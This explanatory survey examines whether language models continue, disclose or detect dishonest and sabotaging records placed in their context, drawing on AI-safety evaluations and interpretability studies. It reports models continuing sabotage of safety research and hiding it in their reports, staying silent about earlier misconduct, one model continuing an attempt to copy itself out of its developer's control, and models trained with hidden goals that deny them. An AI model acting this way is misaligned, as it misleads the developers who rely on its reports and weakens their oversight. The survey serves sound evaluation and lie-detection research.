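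Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared documents with answers more directly. They collected web pages about villains, domination and similar themes, and trained models on the human-written text, paired with suitable prompts. At most 4.6% of the trained models' answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. Training on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material raised the rate to 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. This resembles the gap between documents and demonstrations, but as Vetter and colleagues point out, the synthetic answers differed from the web pages in both phrasing and format, so either could be responsible. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the wording of the harmful answers was identical.

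Bad conduct may still spread differently through fine-tuning than through context. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models misbehaved less as questions moved further from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misconduct. When they instead prompted a model to adopt an evil persona, distance made no difference. The demonstrations in Liu and colleagues' experiment seem to work more like the prompted persona, since leaving out every question related to money or danger lowered the rate for finance by only two points.

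## Do models continue deceit they inherit, and do they notice that it is not theirs?

Most recent models rarely continue a sabotage attempt they inherit partway through a task, although one Claude model did so about one time in seven. They are worse at telling the user what went wrong before they took over. The low rates are also hard to interpret, because a model might treat a record differently if it can tell that someone else wrote it. Most of the evidence concerns sabotage and similar misconduct, which usually involves deceiving someone but isn't the same as lying.

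### Taking over a sabotage attempt

A continuation evaluation starts a model partway through a record of misconduct and checks whether the model continues the misconduct or corrects it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from one in April 2026. Its paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, covers 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. According to an earlier report on the method, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), some tasks serve safety research and others serve ordinary goals, such as making a model better at mathematics. In some scenarios, the research would change or replace the model doing the work.

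The continuation test has four steps:

1. A separate model writes a realistic record of an agent sabotaging its task, including the agent's reasoning and actions.
2. The researchers cut the record off at various points.
3. They give the first part to the model being tested, as the history of its own task.
4. The model carries on working. Other models, with human review, then judge whether it reported and corrected the earlier problems or actively continued the sabotage.

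In an invented example, a company asks an agent to build a test that catches dishonest models. The record shows the agent deleting the hardest questions and planning to call this "removing duplicates". The model being evaluated takes over from the agent just before the final report. It could restore the questions and explain what happened, or it could report the deletions as removed duplicates.

UK AISI tested whether four Claude models would continue sabotage already begun in the record they were given. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in 0%. In a companion test with similar work but no such record, none of the models sabotaged anything, so the record evidently led to the sabotage.

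The more worrying result for honesty is that Mythos Preview often misrepresented its reasoning when it continued the sabotage. For cases where a model continued the sabotage and the inherited record contained reasoning about it, the researchers compared the model's private reasoning with what it told the user. Mythos Preview's output misrepresented its reasoning in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model that reasons about sabotage and then presents the work as harmless comes close to lying in the sense used by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, because its reasoning contradicts what it tells the user. UK AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview was so different.

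### Later models

UK AISI repeated the test for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanied the model's release in July.

| Model | Continued sabotage, April | Continued sabotage, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not reported | 0.8% |
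| Claude Mythos 5 | not reported | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not reported | 0.1% |

The Opus 5 figure is 2 runs out of 1,482. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because in July the institute used new methods to make the scenarios more realistic and tested the released versions of the older models instead of early snapshots. These changes may explain why Mythos Preview's rate fell while Opus 4.7's rose. But all the models in the July column faced the same test, and Mythos 5 continued sabotage more than a hundred times as often as Opus 5.

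The July report also gives rates of discrepancy between reasoning and output of 15.6% for Mythos 5, 5.0% for Mythos Preview and 1.6% for Opus 5. These rates must cover many runs in which the model did not continue the sabotage, because Opus 5 continued it in only two runs, and two runs cannot produce a rate of 1.6%. The drop from 65% to 5.0% therefore does not show that Mythos Preview improved.

A general assessment of a model's conduct can easily miss this weakness. Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour in its own tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but Mythos 5 continued sabotage about 17 times as often. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most respects but was slightly more susceptible to prefilled turns.

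### Stopping without owning up

A model can stop misbehaving without telling anyone that it, or a predecessor, misbehaved. The coding agent from the billing example might run the tests from now on but never mention that its first three reports were false, so the developer would still believe them.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used 500 synthetic records of agents committing misconduct, such as stealing data, sabotaging research or copying a model's weights to an outside server. They cut each record off late in the misconduct, had the tested model write one more response, and scored separately whether that response continued the misconduct and whether it acknowledged it.

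Older models continued the misconduct much more often than newer ones. Claude 3 Haiku did so about 42% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 24%, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 8% and GPT-5.2 about 6%. Release date predicted these results better than model size did. But even the newer models usually didn't acknowledge the misconduct. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged it in about 48% of its responses, Haiku 4.5 in 38% and Sonnet 4.5 in 17%, while most models did so in less than 10%. Haiku 4.5 therefore stopped the misconduct without acknowledging it in at least 54% of cases.

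This silence matters more for honesty than for sabotage, because a model can end a data theft just by stopping, but its earlier lies can still mislead people until it corrects them.

In Anthropic's automated audit, Opus 5 did much better than its predecessors at disclosing its own bad or lazy conduct from earlier in a conversation. Its confessions were sometimes over-dramatic or distracting, and employees who tried the model complained of unprompted apologies for earlier turns. These faults are minor compared with saying nothing, although constant apologies could make users ignore the ones that matter.

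### Does the model know its own words?

The main doubt about all these tests is that models may have prefill awareness, the ability to tell that someone else inserted or edited their earlier turns. If a model recognises that it didn't write the record, its good behaviour may not carry over to a record it produced itself.

Prefill awareness is difficult to measure with misconduct, because a model might reject a criminal plan simply for being criminal. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues therefore used trivial preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. They had GPT-5 write 1,527 such questions, reworded each one seven times, and kept only those on which the tested model chose the same option every time. For Claude Opus 4.5 this left 652 questions. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, in one of three places:

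- **In the reasoning.** The model finds itself midway through a train of thought that leans towards blockbusters, and has to finish it.
- **At the start of the answer.** The first 25 words or so already favour blockbusters and break off in mid-sentence.
- **In an earlier turn.** A complete reply chooses blockbusters, and the user then asks for one final answer.

The researchers recorded two outcomes, resistance and detection. Resistance means that the model's final answer moved away from the inserted position. Detection means that the model answered "not me" when asked afterwards whether all its earlier text was its own.

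With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 had a balanced detection accuracy of 67.6% and a resistance rate of 48.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's success rates at recognising inserted text and its own text, so guessing scores 50%. Opus 4.5 always recognised its own text, so a score of 67.6% means it recognised only about 35% of the insertions.

| Where the text was inserted | Detected | Resisted but did not detect | Detected but went along |
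|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | about 35% | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | about 35% | 12% | 28% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 28% | 4% |

The last row matters most for dishonest records, which consist mainly of complete earlier turns. Outside developers can still insert such turns with recent Claude models, although Anthropic no longer generally lets them start an answer for the model to finish. Opus 4.5 rarely noticed that a turn had been planted, but it often reversed the planted answer anyway. After a planted reply in favour of a manicured lawn, it switched to a wildflower garden and explained that its "first answer", which it had not written, had leaned towards what people conventionally value.

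These detection rates are best treated as a minimum. Models had to answer the standard question immediately, but when Opus 4.5 could reason first, or had a detailed explanation of how insertion works, its balanced accuracy on planted turns rose from near chance to about 70%.

### Style and preference

Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.08 across all eight models, all kinds of insertion and all directions of argument.

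In the first, the researchers had other models reword the inserted text without changing its argument. This multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of detecting the text by 4.7, but had essentially no effect on resistance. In the second, they compared text arguing against the model's usual preference with text arguing for it. Arguing against the preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, but the odds of detection by only 1.7. This suggests that detection depends mostly on whether the text sounds like Opus 4.5, while resistance depends on whether the model disagrees with it.

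Rewording also made detection far more likely in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash. Four of the eight models detected almost nothing in the standard test, but some of them could still notice a gross mismatch. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, detected 96% of the insertions when the researchers rewrote them in internet baby talk.

If style gives an insertion away, matching the model's own style should hide it. The researchers had Opus 4.5 write the insertions in the style of five of its own ordinary answers. Detection fell from about 35% to 6% for reasoning, and to zero for answer openings and earlier turns. Evaluators who want a convincing record should therefore have the tested model write it, or at least imitate that model's style.

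The test's format may also partly explain the 67.6% figure. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had judged inserted reasoning to be foreign, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, mainly the visible label around the reasoning, which it rarely uses for casual questions. A record of ordinary chat turns doesn't contain this clue.

### Disowning misconduct

Opus 4.5 seemed far better at noticing that a record wasn't its own when the record contained serious misconduct. After it had responded to the 500 records of misconduct, the researchers asked whether it had written the earlier messages, and it answered "not me" 88% of the time.

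This figure has no control, because measuring how often Opus 4.5 wrongly disowns its own misconduct would require examples of serious misconduct that it had really committed, and these are hard to obtain. A model that denied writing anything shameful would also score highly, even if it could not recognise its own writing. The wording of the question may also have helped the model answer correctly, since it raised the possibility of a prefill attack.

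Tests on ordinary coding tasks make this explanation more plausible. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a record as their own if the work had succeeded, regardless of which model had done it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite bias and disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. If models tend to claim successes and disown failures, we would expect them to disown crimes too.

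Formatting can also reveal that another model wrote the record. The testing software had added tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages. The normal transcript viewer did not show these tags, but Opus 4.5 could see them and sometimes cited them as evidence that it had not written the messages. In one set of chat logs, it identified the messages as foreign 34% of the time with the tags and 10% of the time without them. On coding tasks, the tags made no clear difference.

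Another experiment suggests that models can reject bad text without identifying it as someone else's. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues repeated the preference test with moral questions and statements about seeking power or deceiving people. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, but its detection accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than guessing. When it objected openly, it treated the question as loaded or said it had overthought its earlier answer. It almost never said that someone else had written the text.

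This is hard to reconcile with the 88%. That figure comes from long records written by another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the difference in style might explain some of the gap. The tendency not to admit serious misconduct might explain the rest.

Models also rarely mention, unprompted, that a turn isn't theirs. In another test, the researchers replaced single assistant turns in ordinary conversations and gave the same conversations to 14 models. When asked directly, several models could tell original turns from replacements well above chance. When models were asked only to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked that a turn wasn't theirs, and they did so rarely.

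### A word the model did not choose

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a model judges its earlier turns by more than how they sound, although the style results could mean that it judges them just as an outside reader would. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. They then forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said that it was an accident.

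The researchers then repeated the conversation, but added the activity pattern that represents "bread" to the model's activations before the forced reply. Claude now tended to accept the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the reply, while the user was asking about it, had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier internal state to determine whether it had been about to say "bread".

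The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested. But the researchers stress that introspection in these models is highly unreliable. The test also used a single random word, which is much easier to disown than a plausible lie.

If a model checks its turns against what it was about to say, a long dishonest record could weaken the check. The model is unlikely to predict a false answer at the start of a record, but after fifty of them it may predict the next one, for the reasons given by the inference account. The false answer would then match what the model was about to say, and it might accept the answer as its own. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would be simple to do with records of different lengths.

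### What a low continuation rate is worth

Models' suspicion that they were being tested might explain some of the low rates. Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage in the April test. But in the full paper on that test, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues found that an early version of Opus 4.7 was notably more likely than the other models to say it might be in an evaluation. All the models could tell the scenarios from real use when asked. A model could presumably act on such a suspicion without mentioning it.

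Other evidence suggests that suspicion is only part of the explanation. Kirk and colleagues found low prefill awareness in all four models. In July, UK AISI had models compare real records of use with synthetic copies. Opus 5 identified the real ones 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 72% for Opus 4.7. Yet Mythos 5 continued seventeen times as much sabotage as Opus 4.7, despite being better at spotting the synthetic records. Three models are too few to settle how much suspicion matters, but they show that a model can be good at recognising tests and still fail one.

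A badly intentioned model would also need unusual skill to pass these tests consistently. As Wang, Mahajan and colleagues point out, it would have to tell planted misconduct from its own, report the planted kind every time, and never reveal its own. Current detection rates are too low for that. A less sinister problem is more likely, in which a model has no hidden plan but doesn't stay consistent with text in someone else's voice. Such a model might correct another model's lies and still go along with its own, and this behaviour can be measured.

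A low continuation rate is therefore good evidence that a model won't readily take up another model's misconduct, but weaker evidence that it would correct its own. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 generally continued an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control once it believed it had begun one. A high rate, like that of Mythos 5, is harder to dismiss, since suspicion about the record would normally lower the rate. Some of these continuations could still come from a model that thinks the record is a story and is playing a role in it.

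More realistic records would narrow the gap. Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 included 163 scenarios that began with real working sessions, chosen because they offered good opportunities to undermine the company's safety work. These sessions lack the oddities of invented ones, but they may still come from a different model.

Models do inherit records from other models in practice, so the tests are useful even if they show little about a model's own misconduct. UK AISI gives the example of a research team that uses several models, where one may take over a task another has begun. Agents can also hand work to each other without a human in between. Products also switch models partway through a conversation, as when Anthropic's safety filters flag a request to Opus 5 and pass it to Opus 4.8.

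In these situations, recognising that it didn't write the record is a useful skill for a model rather than a flaw in the test, as long as the model also reports the deceit. If Opus 4.8 took over the billing program after three false test reports, it would be right to think that it hadn't written them, but it would still need to tell the developer that the tests never ran.

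## Does a model that continues a dishonest record lose its honesty or play a part?

A model that continues a dishonest record loses its honesty at most temporarily, because the record doesn't change its weights and a fresh session starts without it. The dispute is over how to describe the model while the record is in its context. The most detailed measurements fit role-play better than a lasting change in what the model knows. They also suggest that a model can play a part so thoroughly that a lie detector reading its activations would miss the falsehood.

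### Two readings

On the role-play reading, a language model always writes as some character, and training has made an honest assistant the default. A long record of lies leads the model to write as a different character. The model retains the correct information and returns to the honest assistant once the record is removed. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed describing models in terms of role play in *Nature* in 2023, and Anthropic researchers published a related account, the persona selection model, in February 2026. The Bayesian account of speakers expresses the idea mathematically by treating each false answer as evidence about who is talking.

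On the other reading, honesty has to meet the developer's need for a true report in the session she is using, whatever that session already contains. If fifty false reports are enough to make an agent produce a fifty-first, it was honest only as long as nobody set it a bad example. We wouldn't call a bookkeeper honest if he knew the real figures but falsified the accounts whenever his predecessor had.

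Both sides can accept that the weights are unchanged and that the model's knowledge may survive. They disagree partly about whose honesty is in question. Defenders of the role-play reading mean the assistant character, which they see as no less honest than before but not the one speaking. Critics mean the whole system, and can fairly reply that honesty training was meant to keep that character speaking. No experiment will settle this part of the disagreement. But researchers can test another part, which is how easily the honest assistant comes back while the record is still in the context.

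### Five tests on the status report

A coding agent has claimed three times that all 48 tests passed, although its session contains no test run. It has just made the claim a fourth time in its status report.

| Test | If the model is playing a part | If its honesty has given way |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session: give the log to a new session and ask whether any tests ran | It answers that none ran | It answers that none ran |
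| Direct question: "Leave the report aside. Is there a test run in this session?" | It answers no, however many false reports came before | It answers no less and less often as false reports accumulate |
| Correction: "Correct anything untrue in your earlier reports" | It corrects all of them and stays honest afterwards | It corrects some or none, or relapses in the next report |
| Misled user: the developer explains that she will release tonight because the tests passed | It drops the part and warns her | It assures her that the tests passed |
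| Internal measurement: check whether its activations mark "the tests passed" as false | They do | They may or may not |

The fresh session can't show whether the model has lost its honesty or is playing a part, because both readings predict the same answer. It is still worth running, since a model that misreads the log even in a fresh session is careless or confused rather than dishonest.

The direct question is more useful, but it may itself change the part the model is playing. An honest answer could mean that the model has stopped playing a part, or that it has taken on a new one, such as a witness under examination. Varying the length of the record would help distinguish these explanations. If the model answers honestly after three false reports and also after three hundred, the honest assistant is easy to bring back. If honest answers become rare somewhere in between, it seems more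 likely that the model has taken on a new part.

The strongest objection to calling the fourth false report a harmless performance is that it misleads the developer. Anthropic's constitution exempts false statements only when both sides understand them as a performance, and the developer has not agreed to one. If the model is still honest while playing a part, it should tell her the truth once it learns that she is about to rely on the claim. But a convincing dishonest character would also lie when the stakes are high, so a model that reassures her might still be playing the part. That possibility makes the role-play reading both hard to refute and less comforting.

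Some of the training data that Hollinsworth and colleagues collected comes close to this test. They had a model play a liar for four, six or eight exchanges under a written persona. They then deleted the persona, left a note of the true facts in the system message, and had a model write the final answer. In one conversation, the assistant sells a used battery module from an electric car. According to the note, the module tested at 74% of its original capacity, but the assistant has been telling the buyer 92%. When the buyer asks whether the company measured the 92% on its own equipment, the assistant says yes and names the technician, the machine and the date of the test.

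All three details are correct and come from the same note as the true figure. Whatever part the model was playing, it had the facts and used them to make the lie more convincing. But in 4,311 of the 7,412 conversations of this kind, the researchers added a temporary instruction to answer truthfully or deceptively, and it isn't clear whether this conversation is one of them. They also balanced the collection between true and false answers, so it can't show how often a model keeps lying. The model may have taken the buyer for a character in a story too.

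### Looking for the truth inside Gemma

The fullest evidence from a model's activations comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3. For each yes-or-no question, they filled in each answer in turn and recorded the model's activations as it read the answer. They then fitted a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to score true answers higher than false ones. The weights define a direction in the model's activation space, which they call a factuality direction.

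To follow this direction through a conversation, they computed a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the classifier's score, q is a question, a⁺ is its true answer and a⁻ its false one, and the sum runs over all the questions. A positive margin means the activations separate true from false in the expected way, while a negative one means the false answers now score as more factual. To use invented numbers, if the true answer to one question scores 3 and the false answer −2 before a conversation, that question contributes 5 to the margin. If the scores are −1 and 2 afterwards, it contributes −3.

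The researchers told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and gave it two sample answers, one of which placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. After this short warm-up, the factuality direction reversed, even for unrelated science questions. So the classifier may have been detecting which answer suited the situation rather than which answer was true.

They therefore refitted the classifier with opposite-day examples in its training data, which forced it to find a direction that stayed the same whether Gemma was answering straight or in reverse. They found one, so some trace of the truth evidently survives inside the model when it gives false answers in an openly announced game, much as the role-play reading predicts.

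The main experiment used two conversations in which no game was announced. In the first, taken from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the second, an assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers placed both conversations in Gemma's context, though Gemma had written neither. The table shows how often Gemma then answered correctly.

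| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness talk | After the chakra talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

After the conversation about chakras, Gemma's accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero. Guessing would get about half right, so confusion alone doesn't explain the drop.

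Readings along the more robust factuality direction changed along with the answers. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but turned negative for questions about the subject of the conversation, meaning that the false answers now read as the factual ones. This reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model's layers, as soon as the researchers could reliably read factuality, and lasted through the later layers.

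The direction reversed in a similar way when the researchers had Gemma write its own replies in the consciousness conversation and kept the user's side as close to the original as they could. Prefill awareness is therefore less of a concern for this result than for the sabotage tests, although the comparison covers only one conversation. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the smaller 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the direction hardly changed in the 4-billion-parameter one.

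### Changed mind or changed part?

Lampinen, Shanahan and colleagues favour the role-play reading. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of Gemma, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The factuality direction swung back and forth as the model took each side. If the model's knowledge had really changed, it would be unlikely to change back with every message.

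They also ran something like the correction test by adding an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. In it, the user tells the model that it has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic. The scripted reply criticises the earlier answers and gives examples. This exchange moved the direction a good way back towards the truth, but not far enough to make the margin on chakra questions positive again. The speed of the recovery fits the role-play reading, but the other reading predicts that it would be incomplete. Since the researchers wrote the confession themselves, the experiment doesn't show whether Gemma would have confessed.

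The results for fiction fit less well with the idea of a harmless performance. The direction barely changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, which Gemma appeared to have written at the user's request. It changed somewhat more after a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious, but still much less than after the conversations. So the direction changed least where the pretence was most obvious. A dishonest record puts the model in a different position from a storyteller, or an actor who knows that the play is a play, because the model has been making claims in its own voice for several turns.

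Gemma seems to have taken on the character of a believer in chakras rather than a habitual liar. A habitual liar should lie about sound in a vacuum as readily as about chakras, yet Gemma still got 95% of the general questions right. However, neither conversation was a record of deliberate deceit, and a record of obvious lies on many subjects might lead a model to take on a character that answers falsely on more subjects.

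### When a false statement may not be a lie

Wang and colleagues define a lie in terms of what the speaker believes. If the record has reversed what the model represents as true, Gemma's claims about chakras are lies when judged by what it represents in an empty context, but they look like sincere errors when judged by what it represents as it makes them.

Another possibility is that the direction no longer represents truth. The classifier found a pattern that went with truth in short contexts, but in a long conversation the same pattern might go with something else, such as whatever the current character would affirm. The model could then still represent the truth elsewhere, and its false statement would still be a lie. Lampinen and colleagues can't rule this out because they read the activations only after an answer was in place, so they couldn't check whether the direction plays any part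 in producing answers.

A lie detector that relies on the direction would flag the true answer and pass the false one. Attempts to correct the model could go wrong in the same way. In a separate experiment, the researchers steered Gemma along a related direction that made it more likely to answer "yes" in an empty context. After the chakra conversation, the same intervention made it more likely to answer "no". It worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, so success in one long context doesn't guarantee success in another.

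The status report differs from these conversations because the evidence that no test ran is in the agent's own context. Gemma's knowledge of chakras came from its training, and nothing in the conversation contradicted the false claims. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing something if its context contains clear evidence for it. The judge they used to check their labels also had to assume that an act missing from the record never took place. By that standard, an agent that reports "all 48 tests pass" is saying something it believes is false, whatever its activations look like. It is an open question whether evidence in the context also keeps the internal representation from reversing.

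### What lie detectors catch

Hollinsworth and colleagues' results are much more encouraging for lie detection. They trained probes, small classifiers applied to a model's activations, on 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of deception. To check an answer, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the reply, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The difference between the probe's two scores indicates whether the model is maintaining a claim it represents as false. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing would give 50%.

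The best probes scored 98.7% and 98.0% on two collections of agent tasks in which the researchers had told some agents to carry out a hidden side task, slightly better than the strongest monitors that read only the agent's visible actions. The probes also did well when a model stood by an earlier lie. On the politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, all four probe designs scored at least 98% for every model except the smallest.

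The evidence on long contexts is thinner. The training data includes transcripts of up to 190,000 tokens. In 157 of them, Gemma answers a factual question, analyses a long passage and then has to say whether its first answer was a lie. These are training examples, so they don't measure how well the probes work on such cases. The long agent tasks are better evidence. In the longer of the two collections, asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for caused false alarms, so the researchers asked about a hidden side task instead. A developer who suspects false test reports should probably ask about the tests rather than about honesty in general.

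In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to steer customers towards renting computer chips from a fictional company, "Bird Labs", and to deny having this goal, but only if the system message marked the user as an enterprise customer. The model behaved normally for free users, but it gave both groups the same denial when asked about the goal. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers, which were lies, and 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona might be said to believe that it has no hidden goal.

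So the probe seems to follow what the active character represents, not everything the weights contain. This supports the role-play reading, since the same weights can evidently produce two characters with different beliefs. But as Hollinsworth and colleagues point out, a probe may find nothing if the dangerous persona isn't active during the check. An auditor who questions a model in a clean session could therefore get honest answers, and activations that show no sign of dishonesty, from a model that will lie after a long enough record of dishonest answers.

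A record of misconduct can also make lies easier to detect. The researchers placed an example of the hidden behaviour in the turn before the denial, for the Bird Labs model and seven others with hidden goals. The probe's score rose for all eight, including from 91% to 99% for a model that invents citations and from 63% to 93% for one that deliberately gets mathematics questions wrong in English. The example presumably gave each model a clearer representation of what it was denying.

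The opposite happened with Gemma, probably because the content of the record was different. The chakra conversation contained arguments for the false claims, while the added turns showed the misconduct itself. The coding agent's log combines the two, repeating that the tests passed while also showing that no test ran. That evidence might well help the probe after three false reports, but the repetition might outweigh it after three hundred. Nobody appears to have tested probes on dishonest records of different lengths.

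The researchers asked the eight models with hidden goals whether they had been untruthful, and compared how likely each model was to admit it with how likely it was to deny it. This separated lies from honest answers about as well as the probe did, with a median score of 91% for each method. A model can therefore deny a lie and still be measurably more likely to admit having been untruthful than it is after an honest answer. But when the researchers set the threshold to allow at most 2% false alarms, both methods caught only about 40% of the lies for the median model.

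### The user is misled either way

One reply to this dispute is that the distinction makes no difference to the person who relies on the agent's answer. The developer releases untested software whether the agent lied to her, acted a part or had come to represent its own false reports as true. This is the right standard for deciding whether to deploy an agent. A company that sells a coding agent can't excuse a false report by saying that the agent was in character, and a test of honesty should count the report as a failure.

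The distinction matters for finding and correcting a false report. If the agent still represents the truth in an easily accessible form, the developer has a good chance of exposing the lie with a direct question or a probe within the same session. If the record has reversed the representation, the agent's assurances and its activations may both be wrong in the same way. The developer then needs a check from outside the conversation, such as a program that searches the tool messages for a test run, or a fresh session that reads those messages without the agent's summaries.

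The two cases also need different repairs. A model that is playing a part needs a different cue, while a model that reliably becomes dishonest after enough bad examples needs further training, or a developer who keeps such records away from it. A mid-session admission is weak evidence that the problem is over. After the scripted confession in the chakra conversation, the factuality direction still pointed the wrong way for the relevant questions. A developer who gets the agent to admit that it never ran the tests should still run them, and preferably ask for the new status report in a session that doesn't contain the old ones.

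## Does reasoning before the answer help a model resist?

Reasoning before the answer usually helps a model resist mistakes in its context, and in one simple arithmetic test it removed their effect entirely. It helps much less when the context contains a wrong argument than when it contains only a wrong answer. The evidence on honesty is indirect, because as of October 2026 nobody appears to have tested a reasoning model on a long record of lies.

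### Why it might help, and why it might not

Some models write out their reasoning only when prompted to, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Others, often called thinking models, were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they reply.

The coding agent that never ran its tests shows why reasoning before the answer might help. Without reasoning, it has to begin its status report immediately, and the most likely opening is the one it has already used three times. With reasoning, it can first look through the tool messages and write, "There is no test run in this session." That sentence is then in the context, which makes an honest report more likely.

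Reasoning before the answer may not help, because the model also predicts its reasoning from the context. After three hundred false reports, the reasoning may well begin, "The tests passed again, so I'll summarise the fixes."

To use invented numbers, suppose that after a long dishonest record the agent's reasoning reaches the truth 70% of the time. If it does, the agent reports honestly 95% of the time, and if it doesn't, 10% of the time. The chance of an honest report is then:

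0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 69.5%

False reports make up 30.5% of the total: 27% in which the model did not work out the truth in its reasoning, and 3.5% in which it did. The second group contains the clearest lies. Models do lie this way. DeepSeek, for example, identified agreeing with a user as a lie and agreed anyway, and Claude Mythos Preview disguised in its output the sabotage it had described in its reasoning.

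### A hundred turns of addition

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a very simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. At each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the correct replies to "apple" and then "chair" are 12 and 7.

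All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, answering without reasoning, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

The cause could be the length of the conversation or what the researchers call self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even after an error-free history, so length causes some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose.

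Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories with errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history but got worse as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning grows with model size when models answer without thinking. They say this is because larger models are better at finding the likeliest continuation of a text, even when that continuation contains mistakes.

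Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Chain-of-thought prompting did not stop ordinary models from self-conditioning, and telling models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning may have taught the thinking models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the text. The set-up also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn more or less independently. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in non-thinking models, which supports the second reason.

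These were errors rather than lies, and the models didn't have to correct them. The researchers scored each update on its own, so a model could get credit for adding correctly to a total that was already wrong. A coding agent that behaved this way would run its tests from now on but would not correct the three false reports.

### Failed solutions in the context

Reasoning did not protect models from failed solutions to the problem they were solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven reasoning models, including two from the Qwen3 family, on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. They collected wrong solutions from strong open models, using only problems that those models solved some of the time. They then put one or two of these solutions in the tested model's context and told it to verify each one before writing its own.

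The table shows accuracy on 21 problems from a 2025 student mathematics contest, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

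The leading commercial models usually lost only a few points, but the researchers tested them just on mathematics. On very hard science questions, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 57.6% to 34.2% after one wrong draft and to 23.3% after two.

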